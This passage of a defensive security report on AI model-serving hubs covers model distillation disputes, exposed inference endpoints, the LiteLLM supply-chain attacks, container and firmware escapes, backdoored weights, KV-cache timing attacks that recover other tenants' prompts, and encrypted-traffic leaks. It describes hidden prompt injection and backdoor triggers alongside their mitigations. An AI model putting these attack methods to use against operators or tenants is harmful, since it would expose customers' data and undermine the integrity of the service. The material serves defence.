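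This rule also affects honest developers, who may need to change programs that shorten or edit earlier messages. Anthropic started with new accounts on most of the affected models, where it saw the most abuse, and applied the rule to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Theft or competition?

Anthropic argues that distillation is a security problem because the student can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. It also argues that distillation weakens American chip export controls by letting Chinese companies obtain abilities they would otherwise need more computing power to develop. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over covert campaigns that amount to intellectual property theft.

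Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique. According to The Straits Times, they said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitments. The newspaper notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that some prominent early reasoning research built on Google's Gemini.

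In its February post, Anthropic accused the three companies of breaching its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is closer to a contract dispute than to the violation of "corporate law" that Fortune (2026) reported it had alleged. Using stolen cards is fraud whatever the model's answers are used for, and secretly forwarding customers' private data may break privacy laws. Someone can object to both practices without accepting that training on a model's answers is theft.

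The security argument depends on how much ability the student gains. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says distilled models can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training data contains little about those tasks. The September report gives no measurements for either claim.

Khilar measured the gain directly by training a small student on 3,000 queries from each simulated campaign. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the student's mathematics at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. However, a company that relays millions of real requests might make up for less useful prompts by using more of them.

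Results from finished models are harder to interpret. A US government centre judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable openly released model for cyber tasks so far, according to CNN Chile, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. Anthropic also says Zhipu distilled cyber abilities from American models while developing it. But Zhipu also did its own training, so the model's strength doesn't show how much of that strength came from distillation.

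The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, found strong evidence that the companies use it to extract abilities from American models, but considered it far from the only factor. To determine how much distillation contributes, someone would have to train the same large model with and without the collected answers and compare the results.

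## Break-ins through endpoints, serving software and management systems

A customer can copy a model by collecting its answers through normal use of the hub's public interface. Other attackers try to break in through a service exposed by accident, a stolen key or a fault in the software behind the gateway. Faults in lower layers can then let them move from one program to the whole machine, and from there to the whole site.

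### Services that anyone can reach

An exposed endpoint is a service that accepts requests from the whole internet, although its operator meant it only for colleagues or other machines. The usual cause is an unsafe default setting or a change made during testing that nobody reversed.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched an index of internet-connected machines for 15 frameworks that people use to run models or build applications on them. They found 320,102 publicly reachable services on April 20, 2025. They then sent requests without a login to samples of the services running 13 of these frameworks. The table shows six of the 13.

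| Software | Main use | Services found | Share of sample that responded without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models on one's own machine | 155,423 | 80% |
| Open WebUI | A chat page for such models | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Running code from a browser | 24,531 | 14% |
| ComfyUI | Building image-generation workflows | 15,219 | 11% |
| vLLM | High-volume inference | 6,077 | 3% |
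| Ray Serve | Spreading a service over many machines | 365 | 0.5% |

If each framework's services respond at the same rate as its sample, about 133,000 services respond to strangers, and 94% of them run Ollama. A commercial hub is more likely to run vLLM, for which the same method gives only about 170. That figure is rough because only ten of the 362 vLLM services sampled responded. The total of 320,102 is therefore mostly evidence about individuals and small teams. It still matters to a large operator, whose engineers may also start an Ollama server on a spare machine and forget it.

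The total doesn't count separate organisations either. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name that shared two network addresses. They suspect that many such clusters come from a single template, and some could also be decoys.

An open service could let a stranger copy or delete a private model, as well as generate text with it. In the Ollama sample, 57% of services responded to requests to generate text, 75% to requests for a list of models, 54% to requests to upload a model elsewhere and 28% to requests to delete one, though a response doesn't prove that the command would have worked. More than 40% of all the services also used unencrypted connections, on which anyone along the route can read prompts and keys.

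The remedy is to give inference servers only private addresses, require a login even on the private network, and scan the site's public addresses from outside. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports that internet-wide scanners list a new service within hours. A weekly scan therefore leaves attackers several days to reach an exposed server. A rule that stops staff from creating a public address without approval prevents this exposure.

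### Software built for a trusted network

Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that carelessness explains only part of the exposure. Developers of AI serving software also often assume that it will run on a trusted network, which they leave the operator to provide.

Ray is a framework for running Python programs across many machines, so anyone who can submit a job to a Ray cluster can run code on it. According to Hammouchi and Lenzini, its documentation describes the cluster's dashboard as unauthenticated by design, on the assumption that a firewall restricts access. Some operators never set up that firewall, and attackers used the exposed dashboards in a campaign called ShadowRay.

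The makers' position is partly right. A login wouldn't confine a user who has permission to run arbitrary code, so a cluster shared by people who don't trust one another needs isolation enforced outside Ray even with a login. But a login would keep strangers out when someone misconfigures the firewall. Leaving isolation to users also works only if they have read that part of the documentation, and a vulnerability scanner may not warn them, since the software is working as its makers intended.

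A firewall at the edge of the site isn't enough for a shared cluster. Suppose the example hub used Ray to manage its 200 model servers and blocked Ray's interface from the internet. A tenant on one of the 50 rented servers would already be behind that firewall and could use Ray to start a program on the machines that hold the weights. The operator needs a second barrier between the rented servers and the model servers, a login on Ray, and a separate Ray cluster for each group that must be kept separate from the others.

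By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every network that machine is on. That setup let attackers remotely exploit a flaw in how Ollama handles file paths, with full administrator rights. The flaw would have been much harder to reach under the default setting.

### Gateways and the keys they hold

A gateway checks its customers' keys and may also hold its own. For example, a company that buys from five model providers can install a gateway that stores the keys to all five accounts and issues an internal key to each employee. The gateway can store the employees' keys as hashes, which are one-way fingerprints that let it recognise a key without keeping a copy. It can't hash the providers' keys, because it has to send the originals with every request. A thief who reads them can use all five accounts.

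Criminals use stolen keys to run models at the owner's expense or sell the access to others, a practice that security companies call "LLMjacking". At the example hub, a stolen key with a limit of 5,000 tokens a second could run up $4,320 a day at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens. If the key had a daily spending limit of $100, the thief would reach it in about 33 minutes. A spending limit doesn't protect stored files or conversations the key can open, so a key should also carry only the permissions its program needs.

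Three design faults in gateways deserve attention because each can expose keys without a theft of the database:

- **The caller can choose where the gateway sends a request.** Hammouchi and Lenzini describe a 2024 flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, that made it forward requests to such an address with the provider's key attached. A fixed list of permitted destinations closes this route.
- **A test function can start programs.** LiteLLM could also launch a program to check a connection to an outside tool, and attackers have tried to use that feature to collect cloud credentials. Only administrators should have it, and the program should run on a machine that holds no keys.
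- **The gateway logs whole requests.** LiteLLM (2026) reported in March that one kind of custom filter could copy readable API keys into spending logs and monitoring data. The gateway should remove secrets before it writes anything down.

### The two LiteLLM compromises

Attackers can also tamper with the gateway's software before the operator installs it. This happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026).

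On March 24, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its release process. The attacker apparently used credentials stolen through Trivy to upload the packages without going through that process. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

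PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions after about 40 minutes. Around 2,500 organisations were reported as affected, but SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of them were exposed before the packages appeared. It describes the LiteLLM upload as the end of a five-day collection run. SOCRadar sells security services and its figures are reconstructions, so the exact share is uncertain, but the 2,500 total should not be attributed to LiteLLM alone.

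LiteLLM then strengthened its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project began signing its images (ready-to-run copies of the software) and let only one account publish releases, which it tied to a particular laptop in the office. In October, an attacker got past these measures. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis:

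- On May 27, someone at LiteLLM put a file containing the master key to an experimental system into a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
- On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the project keeps its code. This gave the attacker full control of every repository and a way to obtain two engineers' tokens.
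- In the week of the attack, the team relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could start and approve a release.
- On October 21, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The attacker could satisfy the two-person approval rule with two tokens. Approval from a device that an attacker can't reach over the network, as the laptop was meant to be, would have been harder to imitate. The attacker also used a third account to delete the release records, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Operators should therefore send such records to a separate system where the people who make releases can't delete them.

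In its first updates, LiteLLM suggested a different route, through tokens in an internal server's logs. It later warned that some of its early assumptions were wrong or incomplete, and published the analysis as its definitive account.

The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for less than two hours, and the infected images were available for about two and a half. The package placed its code in files that run whenever Python starts, so it could steal credentials even if nobody opened LiteLLM. It also searched the gateway's database for stored provider keys. According to The Vanguard USA, about four and a half hours after the release the attacker was testing which models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. An operator that replaced its keys the next day would have been too late to prevent this.

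The package received about 49,000 downloads in that time. Help Net Security cites a normal rate of about 23 million a week, or roughly 230,000 in the same period. If downloads ran at that rate that morning, about four in five were of other versions. Many users had probably pinned an older version, meaning their installation scripts named the exact version to use. There may also be fewer victims than downloads, since automatic systems can fetch the same package many times.

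Pinning had also protected users of LiteLLM's official image in March. Signatures did not protect users in October, because LiteLLM's own release system signed the malicious version. A signature shows who built a package, so an attacker who controls the build system can produce valid signatures for malicious code.

A hub can add a waiting period, for example by refusing any release less than three days old. This would have avoided both malicious releases, since PyPI removed them within hours. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so the operator needs a quick way to review and admit them. It won't help against a malicious change that nobody discovers for months.

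A dishonest gateway owner is a related danger to customers. The gateway has to decrypt each request to decide where to send it, so its owner can read and store everything, send the request to a cheaper model, or change the answer. If the customer's program is an agent that acts on the answer, a changed line could make it run a harmful command. Encryption between the customer and the gateway doesn't prevent this, because the gateway is one end of the connection. A customer with sensitive work can buy directly from the model's provider, or use a gateway only for text whose disclosure would do little harm. An agent should also ask for approval before it runs commands, even if the answer came directly from the provider.

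### Unsafe data inside inference servers

Serialisation packs an object into a string of bytes so that a program can store or send it. An inference server has to turn the data it receives back into objects in memory. Some formats hold only numbers and text, but others, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions for rebuilding an object. A program that unpacks a malicious pickle may run whatever code the sender chose.

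Developers often use such formats to pass messages between the parts of one server, because they are convenient and only trusted programs should be able to send those messages. This becomes dangerous when the internal connection is open to a wider network, or when data from a customer's request reaches the same unpacking code. Hammouchi and Lenzini list a fault of the second kind in vLLM, where vulnerable versions unpacked part of a request when handling non-text inputs.

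Copied code can spread one such fault across many projects. In 2025, the security company Oligo reported the same unsafe message handling in several inference servers, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, and attributed part of the spread to reused code. When one project fixes its copy, the others stay vulnerable until someone notices that they have the same fault. Running two different inference servers may therefore protect an operator less than it expects. When a warning names a product, the operator should check for that product and also search all its software for the faulty pattern.

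Accepting images, audio and video adds another risk because the decoders for these formats are large programs, often written in languages where a miscalculation can overwrite neighbouring memory. If a server fetches images from addresses given in requests, a caller could also direct it to an internal machine, as with a gateway that lets callers choose destinations.

An attacker with only an ordinary account could use a flaw in serving software to reach the weights in a model server's memory and the prompts of every customer whose requests it was handling. In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz reported flaws in NVIDIA's Triton inference server that could let even someone without a login take control of it.

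Several changes reduce the danger:

- Accept only formats that hold plain data, and check the size and type of every field before using it.
- Require authentication on connections between the server's own parts.
- Turn off image, audio and video input if the model only needs text.
- Otherwise, decode media in a separate process that has no access to the weights, the keys or the internal network, and pass on only the finished numbers.

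The example hub handles only text, so it can switch the media functions off. A hub that needs them has to add a step to each request by running the decoder in a separate process. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the decoder would then gain control of a process with almost nothing in it.

### Model files that run code

A model file can be a program as well as a set of numbers. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the formats that five popular frameworks recommend for sharing models. Some formats hold only weights, so the recipient has to supply the code that defines the model's structure. Others hold everything needed to rebuild the model, which is more convenient but requires the loading software to interpret more content from an untrusted source.

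| Way of sharing | What the recipient loads | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, full object | A pickle containing the model and possibly code | Can run any code, by design |
| PyTorch, weights only | A pickle restricted to numbers and simple types | The model's code must come from somewhere else |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Can run any code, by design |
| Keras in "safe mode" | A text description of the model, and its weights | Flaws in the checks can let code through |
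| ONNX | Weights and a graph limited to predefined operations | Smaller, but many kinds of model don't convert |

Digregorio and colleagues examined the tools that are advertised as secure but still share complete models. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious file run arbitrary code. Some were in Keras's "safe mode", whose files describe the model in JSON. The software that reads these files can look up and call functions named in them, so a file can be dangerous even though JSON, a plain text format that people often assume is harmless, contains no instructions itself.

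The researchers also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that labels such as "safe" made them trust these settings. A threat model that assumes "we only load safe formats" should name the loading software and its version.

Loading only the weights avoids much of the problem, but the model still needs code that defines its structure. If an engineer downloads that code from the same untrusted source as the weights, it can do whatever a malicious pickle could have done. An operator should get the code from a source it trusts and review it before use.

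Hugging Face hosts more than 2.1 million models and scans every upload for known malware. It also checks pickle files for suspicious components, and scanners from two outside companies examine the models. Scanning removes crude attacks with little effort, but a scanner has to recognise the harmful part, and the six new flaws show that it may not be designed to do so. Datasets can be dangerous for the same reason, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through its dataset-processing system.

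The example hub's operator needs to load only one model, which comes from a known owner. Hubs that run models for their customers have a harder problem, because strangers upload new files every day. They can open each file on a machine with no credentials or network connection, convert it to plain weights, and then destroy the machine. If a customer's model needs its own code, the hub should assume the code is hostile and isolate it like any other program from a tenant.

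### From a container to the host

A malicious model that runs code usually starts inside a container. Containers on one machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can access. A kernel flaw or an overly broad permission can let a program escape its container into the host machine. From there it can reach the other containers and any credentials the host uses to manage the cluster.

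Wiz demonstrated in 2024 that this could happen on real model hubs. Its researchers uploaded a model containing their own code to Hugging Face and gained privileges that might have let them reach other customers' models. On Replicate, another hub that runs uploaded models, they found a way to read and change other customers' prompts and results. Replicate's container shared a network with other parts of the service, so the researchers didn't need to get past the kernel. Both companies fixed the faults.

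Accelerators weaken the boundary between a container and its host. A container can't use an accelerator until software on the host connects it to the right devices and drivers. That software runs with high privileges while handling a container that a tenant may have built. In 2024 and 2025, NVIDIA fixed several flaws in its version, the Container Toolkit, that could have let a malicious container take control of its host. Most accelerator clusters need such a tool on every machine, so one flaw can affect the whole site.

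Updating the toolkit closes known flaws. To limit the damage from unknown ones, an operator can put each tenant in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and use containers only to organise that tenant's programs. An attacker who escaped a container would land in a machine that the tenant already controls, and would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach anyone else. Virtual machines take more work to set up with accelerators and may run somewhat slower. They don't help if the host gives every virtual machine the same password or network access, as Replicate's shared network illustrates.

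The example hub rents whole servers, so a tenant gains little by escaping from a container on its own machine. The hub's 200 model servers run only the operator's software. On the rented servers, the layers below the operating system are a greater concern, because a tenant with full control of a server can reach them too.

### Below the operating system

Firmware is the low-level software built into a server's components that starts and controls them. A main board, a network card, a disk and an accelerator can each have their own. Malicious firmware survives a disk wipe, and it can give false information to security tools because it starts before the operating system.

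The baseboard management controller lets administrators restart and configure a server remotely. Attackers can break into it from the management network, using a shared password or a flaw in its login page, or from the server itself, because the operating system usually has a local connection to the controller. A tenant who takes over a controller from the server might then use the management network to attack other controllers. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a login-bypass flaw in a widely used brand of controller software to its list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

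If all 250 controllers at the example hub shared one password, an attacker who stole a single configuration file could switch off every server or install new firmware on it. The operator should give each controller its own password, block controllers from communicating with one another, and let administrators reach them only through a few monitored machines. It should also disable the local connection on rented servers, or restrict it to harmless functions such as reading the temperature.

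Each server needs a firmware check when it passes from one tenant to the next. As an illustration, if each of the 50 rented servers changed hands once a month, the operator would have 600 handovers a year. Reinstalling and verifying all the firmware might take two hours each time, or 1,200 server-hours a year, which is only about 0.3% of the rented servers' total time. The harder part is finding a reliable way to check every component, including the network cards and disks that people tend to forget.

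Attackers can also tamper with hardware or firmware before it reaches the site, or while a part is away for repair. An operator can buy through authorised channels, match serial numbers against the manufacturer's records and keep new equipment on a separate network until it has passed inspection. Few operators could find an altered chip this way. RAND's ratings suggest that only sites that must resist states need to defend against the most elaborate versions of this attack, but weaker attackers can also use altered firmware and counterfeit parts.

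Attestation can help detect altered firmware. As the machine starts, a protected chip records a hash of each piece of software and signs the list. Another machine compares the list with the expected values before sending any weights or customer data. This can catch changes left by the previous tenant, but not a malicious update that the manufacturer has signed and listed as correct. Signature checks on the LiteLLM release in October had the same weakness, since its signature was genuine.

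### What an intruder can alter unseen

An intruder who controls a gateway, an inference server or the machine that server runs on can change the service while it keeps running. If the answers are still fluent, few customers could tell from them that anything was wrong.

Changing prompts is the simplest method. An intruder at the gateway could add a hidden instruction to one customer's requests, such as to recommend a certain supplier or leave a weakness in generated code. The model and its weights would be intact, so testing them would not reveal the tampering. Changing the answers on their way back has a similar effect and gives the intruder more precise control.

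The operator can detect some of this by replaying requests on a trusted machine, as in the method for finding weights hidden in answers. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder altered 15 answers a day at the example hub and the operator replayed one request in 1,000. The operator's chance of catching at least one altered answer would be 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5%, in a day and about 36% over 30 days. Replaying works best against widespread changes, and the operator would almost immediately catch an intruder who altered a tenth of all answers.

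Replaying also fails if the intruder changes the prompt before the trusted machine receives it, because the answer will match the altered prompt. To detect this, the customer's program would have to send a signed hash of the original prompt for the trusted machine to check. A gateway that legitimately adds instructions or removes private details would need to record those changes separately.

Altered weights can be harder to find. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model so that it behaves normally until a particular word, phrase or pattern appears in the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results of several years of research into this problem by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Testers can search the weights for statistical oddities, which is fast but works best on small models and when they have clean models for comparison.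 Working backwards from the model's behaviour to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes far more computation.

Neither approach solves the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs is too large, and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Models also develop similar weaknesses by accident when they learn false shortcuts from their training data, so a suspicious result doesn't prove sabotage.

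A serving hub has an advantage over the testers in that programme, who had to judge finished models without a trusted original. The model's owner can sign a hash of the correct weights, and each server can compare its file with that hash before loading it. Changing even one weight would change the hash. The check must run in software the intruder doesn't control, and the operator should repeat it while the service is running, because an intruder can also alter the copy in memory. The check can't detect a backdoor added before the owner signed the hash.

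Recovery also requires the original weights. Reese and colleagues found that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model, so an operator who finds altered weights should discard them and load a clean copy. The hub therefore needs at least one copy that an administrator of the running service can't overwrite. If the intruder reached the firmware, the operator has to rebuild the server from that level up before loading the clean weights, or the intruder could change them again.

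## Leaks and interference between tenants on shared hardware

A tenant can sometimes learn what other tenants are doing, or damage their work, without a container escape or a stolen key. The attacks in this section exploit shared equipment and do more harm than slowing other tenants down. Whether they work depends on what the hub lets its customers share. At the example hub, API customers share inference servers, while renters have whole servers to themselves until the next renter takes over.

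### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster answer

An inference server that still holds the KV cache for a prompt's opening text can skip processing that text again, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. The match has to be exact and start at the first token, because each token's cache depends on everything before it. In one test in *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that the first token of a cached request arrived after about 150 milliseconds, and after about 417 milliseconds when they delayed it to look uncached.

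If customers share the cache, this difference reveals what other customers have sent. Suppose a law firm sends a long contract to the example hub, and a rival has an earlier draft. The rival sends the draft's opening pages and gets an unusually fast answer, so some customer must have sent the same text recently. The rival can then add different prices to the end and see which one gets an even faster answer. This requires only an ordinary account, a good guess at the opening text and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which many companies publish.

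The order of the answers can reveal the same thing. Some servers move the waiting request with the longest cached match to the front of the queue, so an attacker can send a batch of guesses and see which one is answered first.

### From laboratory attacks to commercial services

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) describes an attack that reconstructed prompts one token at a time from the order in which the server returned answers. A second language model suggested likely next tokens, and the attack tested them against the server. The attack targeted Llama2-13B, served with the open-source inference server SGLang on a single NVIDIA A100 accelerator.

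The attack recovered at least part of the prompt in 95% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted only the details a user had filled in. In one case, 60 requests were enough to recover a user's sex, age, weight and height from a health template. Unknown text took far more requests, averaging between about 1,500 and 4,800 for a whole prompt, depending on the dataset, and a single rare word could take thousands.

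Wu and colleagues measured these success rates with only one other user on the server. In a separate test, the attack recovered much shorter pieces of text once there were more than 200 users, because new requests pushed the victim's cache out of memory. Those 200 users together sent less than one request a second. Each of the example hub's 200 model servers handles about 8.5 requests a second, but also has more memory.

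Yan and Zhang model whether an attacker can guess a cached entry before the server deletes it. If the server deletes a given entry at an average rate *λ*, the chance that the entry lasts for a time *T* is *e*^(−*λT*). If entries at the example hub lasted five minutes on average and an attacker sent one guess a second, an entry would have an 82% chance of surviving 60 guesses, but only about a 4% chance of surviving 1,000. Short secrets inside a known template are therefore the realistic target at a busy hub. Moving caches to ordinary memory or disks, as many production systems do, gives the attacker more time.

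The attacker's guess also has to reach the machine that holds the victim's cache, a problem Wu and colleagues left open for public clouds. With random routing, the chance at the example hub would be one in 200 per request. But a scheduler that sends repeated text to the machine that has already processed it will route a correct guess to the victim's machine.

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters and compared response times for new prompts with those for prompts that shared 95% of their text with an earlier one. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

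They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers on at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this was a text-embedding model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

Gu and colleagues could tell whether someone had sent a long text that the researchers already knew, but they couldn't extract unknown prompts in practice. They couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token, and repeating a measurement didn't help because the first attempt had put their own guess in the cache. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its model before publication.

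### Gateways that merge their customers

A provider's separation between customers can fail if a gateway hides who they are. A gateway often forwards everyone's requests with one provider key, so the provider treats all the gateway's users as one customer and lets them share a cache. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open-source gateways by sending a long random text from one account, then the same text from a second account with a different gateway key. On all five gateways, with both OpenAI and Anthropic as providers, the second account read the first one's cache.

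Measuring time was unnecessary because the providers report the number of cached input tokens with each answer. A provider that disguises its response times therefore gains little if its bills still reveal the same information.

On the commercial gateway OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues found reads between accounts for 12 of 28 popular models. One model tested negative, 11 gave unclear results, and four were not tested. On one route, they also recovered eight consecutive words from a hidden text. Each word was one of four known options, so they recovered only 16 bits of information, but the result showed that token-by-token recovery can work on a live service.

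Customers who supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter were not exposed in any of five trials. The gateway's owner may not be able to give every customer that protection. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create more organisations themselves. Anthropic's own API separates caches by workspace and limits each organisation to 100 workspaces. A gateway with more customers than that needs another way to identify each customer to the cache.

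### What separate caches cost

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the leak to one design fault: servers look up cache entries by text alone. If the lookup also includes a secret value tied to the customer's login, another customer's identical text no longer matches. Separate caches work well in tests. Yan and Zhang tested three published attacks with and without separate caches, and also against their own defence, *Mirage*. The table shows how often each attack found its target within 10,000 guesses.

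| Attack and target | Model | No defence | Separate caches | *Mirage* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird, one token | DeepSeek-14B | 92.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| EarlyBird, one token | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| InputSnatch, a name and medical condition | DeepSeek-14B | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| InputSnatch, a name and medical condition | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiLeak, one sensitive token | DeepSeek-14B | 68.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
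| OptiLeak, one sensitive token | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attacks that measure time work better on large models, which take longer to process a prompt and so save more time by skipping that work. OptiLeak uses the order in which answers come back and works about equally well on large and small models. These results don't support the claim in *Governing the KV Cache* that earlier attacks, including EarlyBird and InputSnatch, succeed every time. Yan and Zhang let the server handle only one request at a time in these tests, which favours the attacker.

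Estimates of how much separate caches reduce performance vary widely. Gu and colleagues expected a small effect, because different users rarely send the same long text. Yan and Zhang found that separate caches raised the median wait for the first token by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the server could carry only about five-eighths of the load it could otherwise carry. If the example hub lost the same share of its capacity, its limit would fall from 1,000,000 to about 625,000 tokens a second, below its normal load of 700,000.

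These measurements come from researchers promoting an alternative, and they depend on how much text the test users had in common. Much of the text that customers share is public, such as the standard instructions of a popular coding tool. Sun and colleagues calculated that sharing the cache for that public part and separating everything after it raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5% in 5,713 replayed requests.

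Other designs try to keep more of the cache shared. *CachePrune* (2026) withholds only the entries it identifies as sensitive. It can miss secrets that look like ordinary text, as a contract clause or an unreleased product name may. *Mirage* counts how many different continuations people try after the same opening text. Once there are too many, it delays the entire answer so that it looks uncached, while the accelerator continues at full speed. Legitimate users of the same text also wait during an attack, and the operator must still decide which text is public enough to exempt.

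A hub can choose between these options by checking its records for how many reused tokens came from a different customer. If most customers reuse only their own earlier text, separate caches add little computation. For the example hub, a sensible default would be a separate cache for each customer and a shared one for public instructions that the operator has approved.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

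Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without having an account at the hub. Encryption hides the words in an answer, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Chat services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so the packets reflect how long each piece of text is and when it was sent. Gu and colleagues cite 2024 research that partly reconstructed encrypted answers from token lengths.

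In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published a broader attack called Whisper Leak. They trained classifiers to recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, using only packet sizes and timing. Across 28 models from major providers, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers projected that, for many of the models, an observer could flag 5% to 20% of conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it.

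That projection goes beyond the data, because the test used about 11,700 unrelated questions, too few to measure very rare false alarms well. The observer also has to train a classifier for each model and topic. But an internet provider or a state can watch many users for months. Heavy traffic at the hub doesn't hide them, because the observer can watch each user's own connection. If one in 10,000 of the example hub's 147 million daily requests concerned a sensitive topic, 5% to 20% of those would be about 700 to 2,900 requests a day.

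OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral added a similar field. Padding hides the size of each token but not its timing. A service can also send tokens in larger groups, but answers then appear less smoothly. The researchers found that these measures reduced the leak without removing it.

Padding can undermine the protection of weights. If the example hub added an average of 16 bytes to every token, it would send about 970 gigabytes of random data a day, and a thief who controlled the inference servers could replace that data with pieces of the model. If the thief's accounts received a tenth of the answers, the thief could extract the full 1-terabyte model in about ten days, compared with 413 days by hiding it in ordinary text. The gateway should therefore add the padding after the answers have passed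 the egress limit, so that the inference servers never choose its contents.

### Data left in memory

An accelerator may still hold one program's data when the next program starts. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits used an attack called LeftoverLocals to show that some accelerators didn't clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a second program collected about 181 megabytes while a 7-billion-parameter model answered one query, enough to reconstruct the answer. Some Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination chips had the same fault, but the researchers didn't find it on NVIDIA chips.

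The attacker has to run a program on the same accelerator as the victim. A customer who only sends prompts can't do this, so the attack wouldn't work through the example hub's API. It would be a danger at a site where tenants share accelerators. The example hub faces a similar risk when a rented server passes from one tenant to the next, so the operator should clear every kind of memory on the accelerators, as well as the disks, at each handover.

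Ordinary software can leave data behind too. Wu and colleagues recall that OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. A library had reused network connections without properly separating the users' data. A team should therefore look for anything left over from one customer's request that the next request could access, including connections, temporary files and buffers.

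### Flipping bits in another tenant's model

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. Reading the same rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025, GPUHammer, from the University of Toronto, showed that a program could do this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, producing eight bit flips. Changing one well-chosen bit in the weights of an image-recognition model reduced its accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

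GPUHammer damaged data but didn't reveal it. In 2026, the Toronto group's GPUBreach flipped bits in the tables that control which parts of the accelerator's memory each program can use. The attacking program could then read and change other programs' data.

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair changes. On the A6000, this slows inference by up to 10% and takes about 6% of the memory. The usual form repairs one changed bit in a block and detects two, but it may miss three or more. The Toronto group found no bit flips on an A100, which uses a different kind of memory, HBM. Newer data-centre accelerators also have error correction inside the memory chips. One negative test can't show that these accelerators are immune, since researchers needed years to adapt Rowhammer to each new generation of ordinary memory.

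As with leftover data, the attacker must run code on the victim's accelerator. The example hub prevents this by renting whole servers. A site that shares accelerators should keep ECC on and treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as a possible attack.

### What confidential computing protects

Separate caches and whole-server rentals protect tenants from one another, but not from the operator. Confidential computing protects tenants from the operator by running a tenant's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory even the operating system can't read. The processor encrypts this memory and turns off debugging tools that could expose its contents.

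The accelerator needs the same protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators with their own TEEs, such as NVIDIA's H100, which receive encrypted data and decrypt it internally. Older accelerators can be attached to the main processor's TEE, but data then travels between the two unencrypted.

The model's owner uses attestation to check what is running in a TEE before releasing the weights to it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the process works as follows:

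1. The parties review the source code of the program that will run the model. They build it independently and check that they get identical files, then record a hash of the result.
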